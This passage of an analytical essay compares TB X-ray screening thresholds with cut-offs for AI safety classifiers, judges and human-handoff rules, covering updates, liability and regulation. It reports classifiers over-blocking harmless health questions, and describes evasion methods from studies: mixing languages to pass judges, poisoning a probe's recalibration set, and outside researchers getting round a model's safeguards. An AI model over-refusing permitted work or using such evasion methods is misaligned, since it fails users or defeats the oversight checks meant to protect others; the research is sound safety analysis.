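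In the overnight case, a shared evaluator would depend on the developer to submit version 7 before release. Otherwise, programmes would use the wrong threshold in the meantime. With early access, the evaluator could confirm within days that the threshold of 52 had become about 21. Its confirmation would carry more weight than the developer's own, since a company has some interest in describing an update as minor.

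Repeated evaluation is harder to fund than the collection, because somebody has to test every new version of every product for years. Donors get tired of funding routine work. Fees from developers would be steadier, but an evaluator that depends on the companies it tests has a reason to be lenient. A small charge on each licence that programmes buy through a shared catalogue would avoid both problems, though in 2023 the Stop TB Partnership's catalogue listed only two of the 17 products on sale.

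### Who decides how many cases to miss

Developers, deployers and shared evaluators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues call it a programmatic decision, meaning that it depends on priorities and resources as well as accuracy, though many people treat it as a technical setting with a correct value that a good enough study will find. In their 2023 review, Geric and colleagues go further and include the economic and political issues around the software among those that regulation still has to settle.

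For *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight managers and staff of the MSF project in Manila, as well as local health officials, doctors and residents. Several staff described a "sweet spot" for the threshold, which moved with the number of people who came to the truck and the number of working Xpert machines. The threshold that looked right therefore depended on a budget whose size somebody had chosen.

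At WHO's price of $13 a test, raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved the Manila team about $740 for each known case it gave up. Many people would say that finding a person with TB is worth more than that. The decision also affected whose illness would be found, but it was probably sensible, because a backlog at the laboratory would have delayed treatment for everyone else.

It is less clear who has the right to choose the threshold than the argument for deployers suggests. The deployer knows the laboratory and pays for the tests, but the people whose TB it misses are the ones harmed. In Manila the deployer was a foreign charity working with the city's health department. The residents Phillips and colleagues interviewed knew little about the software, and one believed it could detect every disease because it was computerised. People who believe that can't object to a threshold. *Strengthening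 the TB response with artificial intelligence and the right to health* (Citro, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025), a letter co-written by members of patients' groups in Ukraine and Indonesia, lists algorithmic bias and doubts about safety and efficacy among the risks to the rights of people with TB. The choice of threshold affects bias, safety and efficacy.

People can have a view on how many tests are worth doing to find one more case, or on whether women and men with tuberculosis should have the same chance of being found. A health ministry could settle those questions openly with patients' groups, and a statistician could then turn the answers into a threshold. Asking the public to choose between thresholds of 28 and 32 would be pointless, because nobody can interpret the numbers without the data behind them.

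Writing the answer down would also help with the overnight update. A policy of doing up to 50 tests to find one more case means the same on version 7 as on version 6, so the programme only has to find the new score that fits it. If the programme has recorded only the threshold score, 52, nobody can tell what that threshold was meant to achieve.

### Liability for a threshold

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from cases about other software. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a Stanford HAI brief, reviews 803 court cases and studies 51 decisions about physical injuries. In one type of case, a patient blames an injury on faulty software that a hospital used to manage care. The brief's example is *Lowe v. Cerner*, a suit against a maker of hospital records systems. The patient may sue the developer, the hospital for negligently maintaining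 the software, or both. Responsibility for a threshold is hard to assign between them because the developer supplies a default and the hospital can often change it.

According to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper for surgeons, a developer could be liable for failing to test its model on appropriate data or for failing to warn users about limits it knew of, such as patients on whom nobody had validated the model. A developer that sells one default threshold worldwide, knowing that it fails in southern Africa, would risk liability for failing to warn users.

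Deployers that set their own thresholds also take on legal risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review, suggests that the developer should be responsible for a tool that works autonomously and the clinician for one that only assists. In Manila, radiologists read only the X-rays above the threshold and the software worked alone on the rest, so under this rule the developer would be responsible for the missed cases. But the review adds that a facility that customises an algorithm can also be responsible. That point concerns algorithms that keep changing after sale, and a new threshold is a much smaller change, but a developer's lawyer would still argue that it makes the deployer responsible.

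A programme that keeps the default threshold ignores WHO's advice, and one that sets its own takes on part of the blame if that threshold is wrong. A programme's best protection is probably a record of the data it used and the reasons for its choice. Stanford HAI notes that patients who sue doctors struggle to prove that an error was foreseeable when a model works well for some groups and badly for others. In TB screening, however, neither developer nor deployer could easily claim to be surprised by such an error, because WHO has said since 2021 that accuracy at a given threshold varies from place to place.

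The records may mislead a court. Some radiologists in Manila told Phillips and colleagues that when the software flagged an X-ray that looked normal to them, they ticked the finding on the form even though they disagreed. Anyone who read the form later would conclude that a human had confirmed the result. Staff also said they still felt responsible for people with low scores and wanted the power to send them for a test.

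Lawsuits are unlikely to keep anyone careful in TB screening. The 15 extra people the programme misses after the overnight update won't know that a different threshold would have caught them, and many could not afford a lawyer. Contracts are more promising. Stanford HAI advises hospitals to use licensing contracts to make developers accept their share of liability, and to negotiate around disclaimers that shift it to users. A district health office has little bargaining power, but a national programme or a shared procurement catalogue has more.

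If such a contract only required the developer to warn users, it could make things worse. The developer could most easily protect itself by adding a standard line to the release notes telling users to recalibrate after every update. In the overnight case, this would shift the blame to the programme without informing it that its threshold of 52 should now be about 21. A better contract would require the developer to announce each update several weeks ahead, supply the equivalent thresholds with the evidence for them, and keep the old version running until the programme has reset its thresholds.

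## How far the lesson carries to general-purpose models

A TB programme can ask its supplier which threshold on the next version of the software corresponds to 52 on the current one. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, has no equivalent number. The same model may summarise a medical record for one doctor and draft a letter to an insurer for the next, and much of what it writes cannot be checked against a laboratory test.

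| | CAD for TB | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding likely TB on a chest X-ray | Whatever the user asks |
| Output | One score per image | Text, or actions such as sending an email |
| What the deployer can adjust | The threshold | Instructions, permissions and rules for involving a human, but often not the developer's safety filters |
| Test of truth | Sputum culture or Xpert | Sometimes a fact in a record, often an expert's opinion |
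| Whom a bad setting harms | Mainly the people the programme screens | The deployer's users, and sometimes strangers |
| Whether anyone tries to defeat it | No | Yes |

### Settings that do part of a threshold's job

For general-purpose models, the closest equivalent to a CAD threshold is the rule for passing a case to a human. Some models return a probability with each answer, so a deployer can let the software act alone when the probability is above, say, 0.9 and send everything else to staff. The right cutoff depends on how much staff time the deployer is willing to use to avoid one error.

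Safety classifiers also have a cut-off. These smaller models score requests or answers for danger and block any that score too high. The developer of the main model often sets the cut-off. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two methods to choose it. One picks the cut-off with the highest Youden index, as many CAD studies do. The other uses the lowest score among the known harmful examples, so that the classifier misses none of them. But the cut-off then depends on a single example, and the next harmful request may score lower.

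A deployer can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model before any user types, but can't adjust it in numerical steps, and a sentence that fixes one task can change the answers to another. Tool permissions determine whether the model can read a record, order a test or send an email. Removing a permission limits the damage a mistake can do without making mistakes rarer, so it suits a hospital that can't measure how often the model is wrong.

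### Cut-offs after an update, or in another language

The overnight CAD4TB update has a close parallel in guardrail probes, simple classifiers that score each request using a language model's internal activity and flag it as harmful if the score reaches a cut-off. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each cut-off to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the language model with a newer public version without changing the cut-off. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless requests flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with 10,000 harmless requests a day would have blocked about 1,500 of them instead of 100. The AUC fell by less than 0.006.

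A service would notice that quickly. When Shire and Kim moved from one version of Mistral's small instruction-following model to the next, the probe instead almost stopped flagging harmless requests, and the share of harmful ones it caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with hardly any change in AUC. As with CAD, a drop in alarms doesn't prompt complaints, so a service could miss the problem.

Most updates are probably less disruptive than these. In nine comparisons, the update mostly turned a raw model into one that follows instructions, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine were closer to the upgrades a deployer encounters. In those, the rate at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the model received the requests, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

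Resetting the cut-off takes less work than it does in TB screening. Shire and Kim scored a stored set of harmless requests on the new model, reset the cut-off, and got the false-alarm rate back to about 1% without labelling anything new. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Someone could also sabotage the reset by planting requests in the stored set, which TB programmes don't have to worry about with their X-rays. With 1,000 stored requests and a 1% target, about ten should score above the cut-off. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful requests that scored very high, the new cut-off rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

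Language can matter as much as an update. Developers and deployers use language models as judges to score answers and filter out bad ones. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same material in 23 languages. The judges usually ranked the better of two answers higher more than 90% of the time. With one cut-off for all languages, however, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In a safety test, one judge passed 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. Like the AUC, ranking accuracy does not show whether a cut-off that works in one setting will work in another.

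Separate cut-offs for each language would help honest users, but others could get around them by mixing languages. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English sentences. A language detector classified 44% of these prompts as English, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

The rule for passing cases to a human can fail some users even when the model makes few errors. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 everyday requests, such as asking for the time, to three companies' models in 51 languages. With a confidence cut-off of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests alone, but only 36% of the Swahili and 27% of the Javanese. The models' error rate on the requests they handled was at most 8.2% in any language. A manager who looked only at errors would miss that 64% of Swahili requests waited for a member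 of staff, compared with 41% of English ones.

Fitting a separate threshold to each language, with a target of 5% errors, still left English 17 to 19 points ahead of the average. The scores of right and wrong answers overlap more in most other languages, as CAD scores do for people with earlier TB. Translating each request into English first nearly closed the gap at 0.9, because it changed the text the model read. Easy requests also make the models look better than they are. When the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, up to 29% of the answers gpt-6-luna accepted were wrong, with the worst result in Urdu. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) adds that thresholds checked only in English make decisions much less reliable in languages with less training data, and users get no warning.

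Results on new kinds of content are harder to interpret. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, trained safety classifiers on examples from seven sources. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was about 91 out of 100 on fresh examples from the same sources and between 37 and 66 on two new sources. Part of that drop comes from lower prevalence. The published figures imply that over half of the familiar test examples were unsafe, but only about a quarter or less of the new ones. By a rough calculation, this difference alone would lower an F1 of 91 to a little over 70. Lower prevalence may therefore explain most of the drop for the classifiers that scored 66, but the one that scored 37 did perform worse on the new content.

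A cut-off can both raise false alarms and miss real problems. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tuned a filter for AI agents until it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. On new kinds of legitimate task, the filter flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of another's. For the first model, the stricter cut-off also reduced the real problems it caught from 11 out of 19 to one.

Local work isn't always necessary, though. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a classifier for Google's Gemma model, adjusted with a few examples from one language with little training data, worked equally well in others (an F1 of 0.91 in both cases). For Meta's Llama, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.63. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that English was the least safe language for about a third of 61 model configurations.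 As with HIV and CAD, a deployer can't assume the direction of the error.

### Tests on a hospital's own records

Hospitals have found similar gaps when moving language models or prompts from one site to another. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports that a model that assigns diagnosis codes had an F1 of 0.75 at its home hospital and 0.62 at a second one. In *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025), prompts for liver MRI reports scored 0.62 to 0.69 on a combined quality measure when moved to another hospital. With that hospital's terminology and 25 of its own reports as examples, the score was about 0.77. The researchers needed 1,009 reports to measure that improvement, so evaluating a prompt can take far more data than adapting it.

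A lower score at a second site doesn't prove that anything failed to transfer. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, an off-the-shelf model, Qwen2.5-7B, sorted patients' messages by type. Its F1 was almost 20 points lower on a second health platform than on the first. Nobody had tuned it to either platform, so the second platform's messages were probably harder to sort. But a developer can't discover that difference from its own data.

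*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make local tests easier to repeat. A language model read the notes on 68 Stanford patients and drafted 675 questions a doctor might ask when admitting them, each with an answer drawn from the record. Physicians reviewed every question and answer, and the team kept 508. The best of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% for GPT-5.4.

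In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts the models gave matched the record, so the main problem was omission. A doctor can check a doubtful statement against the notes, but nothing in the summary prompts them to look for a fact it left out. Some of the omissions are debatable, since the models scored better when Cahoon and colleagues allowed several acceptable answers.

The team later generated new questions from admissions two years later, without further help from physicians, and they were about as hard as the originals. As with sepsis models, the hospital's records already contain the answers. A small hospital could run a question generator that Stanford's physicians had checked, though it would have to trust that the generator works with the way its own staff write notes.

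Even hospitals that build their own tools don't always retest accuracy when they study how the tools are used. Duke University's health system runs Scout, a model that searches patient records and cites its sources. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers who uses Scout and how, but a new evaluation of its performance was outside the study's scope. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a study across several hospitals, recommends testing a model on local reports, freezing its version and retesting before each upgrade. Newer models did better on average in that study, but results varied so much within each generation that release date was a poor guide to quality.

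### Good models, poor results with people

Tests on records still leave out the person who asks the question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine medical scenarios at home. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

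When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at identifying the right action, and worse at identifying relevant conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

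In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the trial's data to find where accuracy was lost.

| What the test used | Relevant condition named | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scenario, written by doctors | 95% | |
| One message in the participant's own words | 83% | 12 points |
| A whole conversation between participant and model | 64% | 19 points |
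| The participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

A developer could measure the first two losses with recorded messages and conversations, but the last depends on what people do with the advice. Bean and colleagues found that the models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were right, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did not reproduce this result. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on a scenario were unrelated to how real people did on it.

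The three models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill. A current model may ask better questions when a patient leaves something out, which would recover part of the 31 points lost in the first two steps. Wording alone can still matter, at least for small models. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 12 models with up to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of questions correctly when the facts were written in clinical language and 53% to 55% when the same facts were written in two versions of a patient's voice. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better models will give better results with real users.

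The trial weakens the argument that only a deployer can test a model on people. Each participant received £2.25, less than £3,000 in total, which any large developer could afford. A hospital would still need to test the model on its own patients and with its own instructions, but it could build on the developer's results.

### When the harm falls on strangers

A poor TB threshold mainly harms people in the programme's own area, including those infected by missed cases, and this is much of the argument for setting it locally. General-purpose models can also harm people who have no connection with the deployer. For example, if an attacker uses a deployer's account to get a model's help breaking into a power company's network, the company's customers suffer.

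The rule for when a TB test is worth doing shows why local tuning goes wrong here. Let *p* be the probability that a request comes from an attacker. Blocking it does more good than harm on average when

*p* × (harm from helping an attacker) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of blocking a legitimate user)

A deployer deals every day with legitimate requests that its model wrongly blocks, but it suffers almost none of the harm from dangerous requests that the model lets through. It would therefore let too much through even if it had perfect data. An attacker also needs only one permissive deployer, so if a thousand deployers set their own thresholds, everyone's protection would depend on the loosest one.

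Anthropic set the thresholds itself when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system told the user. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. On average, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

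That average could be badly wrong for a hospital. Almost all biology requests went to the weaker model at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and doctors presumably ask about infections and drugs far more often than lawyers do. On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology interventions by about 85% in its tests, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. A hospital that evaluated Fable 5 in July would have measured a mixture of two models, and its doctors would have been using a different mixture by mid-August.

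The hospital could at least count the interventions that the system announced, but it could not count hidden ones. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's launch description of measures that reduce Claude's effectiveness, without the user being told, when it is used to develop competing models (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so few hospitals would ever encounter them. But anyone testing a model locally assumes that it performs as well as it can, and hidden measures make that impossible to check.

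A developer can keep central control and still use different settings for different users. Anthropic offers the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Attackers are much rarer in a vetted group, so *p* is lower and a looser setting is right. Unlike in local tuning, the developer checks who the users are.

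Developers face the same one-sided feedback as CAD companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic changed its approach in the same September release. People an attacker might have harmed don't write to complain, so commercial pressure pushes a developer towards looser safeguards.

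Outsiders therefore have a role here too, and some of them got further than Anthropic's own programme. That programme paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Amazon researchers also got round the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor case, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but also flags more ordinary coding requests.

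### Who has to test a general-purpose model

European law puts this duty mainly on the provider. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that has released a general-purpose model since August 2025 must document how it tested the model and give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carry systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

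A company that modifies a model can also become a provider. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require the modification to use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. A hospital that writes a system prompt or trains a model further on its own records will use far less than that. But if it turned a general-purpose system into a diagnostic tool, it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

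In the United States, testing before release depends on an agreement between the government and developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Ten days after the order, the government responded to the Amazon report by applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

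Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The company also promised government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The promise is voluntary, but a developer that refused would know that the government can take its product off the market within a day. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, which seems fair.

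Both systems concentrate on severe risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and neither requires anyone to check whether a model gives good answers to a particular hospital's patients.

### A sign-off in two parts

Raman and colleagues propose a form that could fill part of this gap. The designers of a medical benchmark answer factual questions about it once, such as who wrote the test cases and whether each case was a single message. Each organisation that plans to use a model then notes whether the same conditions hold for its own users. For the benchmark in the Oxford trial, doctors wrote the cases and included all the necessary information. A hospital that planned to let patients type their own questions would have to write "no" for whether doctors write the messages and "partially" for whether the messages include all the necessary information.

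The same division could cover the release and use of a model, with two signatures instead of one.

| | Developer's release statement | Deployer's statement of use |
|---|---|---|
| What the signatory vouches for | This version has the stated abilities and limits, and its safeguards withstand misuse | This version, with these settings, is good enough for this task and these people |
| Settings it records | Safety classifiers, topics that go to another model, and what deployers may change | System prompt, tool permissions and the rule for passing cases to a human |
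| Evidence | Results by language and type of user, a trial with people, and an outside body's attempt to break the safeguards | Results on the deployer's own cases, including those the model handled alone, and the reason for each setting |
| Events that void it | A new version, a change to the safeguards, or a jailbreak that unlocks serious harm | Any of the developer's events, a new prompt, tool, language or group of users, or a jump in the share of cases that go to staff |

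Suppose a group of clinics lets a model answer patients' messages when its confidence is 0.9 or more and sends the rest to a nurse. Before signing, the clinics want to know how often the model is wrong when it answers alone. If the true rate is about 5%, the formula in WHO's toolkit shows that they need to check about 460 of these answers to estimate it within two percentage points. At three minutes each, a nurse could do this in 23 hours, and the clinics would have to repeat it for each language in which they vouch for the model. This is cheaper than testing people with low scores in a TB programme, but the evidence is weaker because the nurse's opinion has to serve as the reference standard.

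The argument for splitting the sign-off is that each party vouches only for what it can know, since the clinics can't tell whether the safeguards would stop an attacker and the developer can't tell how the clinics' patients describe their symptoms. Under the list of voiding events, an overnight update that voids the developer's statement also voids the clinics' statement the same day, so someone has to check the settings before months of missed cases accumulate.

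Frequent changes are the main practical objection. Anthropic changed its safeguards by 1 July, on 7 August and at the start of September, which would have voided every deployer's statement three times in under three months. Few clinics would repeat 23 hours of checking each time. They could save the messages they had already checked, run them through the changed system, and repeat the full test only if the answers had clearly got worse. Advance notice is harder to arrange. Several weeks' warning makes sense for a CAD update, but a developer that waited that long to fix a serious jailbreak would leave everyone exposed. Security fixes would need to take effect at once, and clinics would send more messages to nurses until they had rerun the saved messages.

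The statements could also become a formality. A developer might vouch for two narrow uses and leave everything else to its customers, much as a CAD company could tell every user to recalibrate. A clinic might sign without testing anything. A health ministry or an insurer could at least see what had been left blank, but that helps only if one of them refuses to accept an incomplete form.

A developer and a deployer can each sign an accurate statement about a system, and its users can still get the wrong answer. In the Oxford trial, a developer could truthfully have signed that its model named a relevant condition 95% of the time, and a deployer could have signed that its instructions were clear and its permissions safe. Users would still have reached the wrong answer two times in three. The deployer's evidence therefore has to include what users do after reading the advice, which takes longer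 to check than a file of messages.

The scheme also assumes that the deployer is separate from the developer. Many people ask a chatbot about their health with no hospital or clinic in between, so nobody else would write a statement of use. For those conversations, the developer is also the deployer and would have to sign both statements. It already controls the system prompt and the safety classifiers, and it could run a trial like Oxford's on each major version before release.
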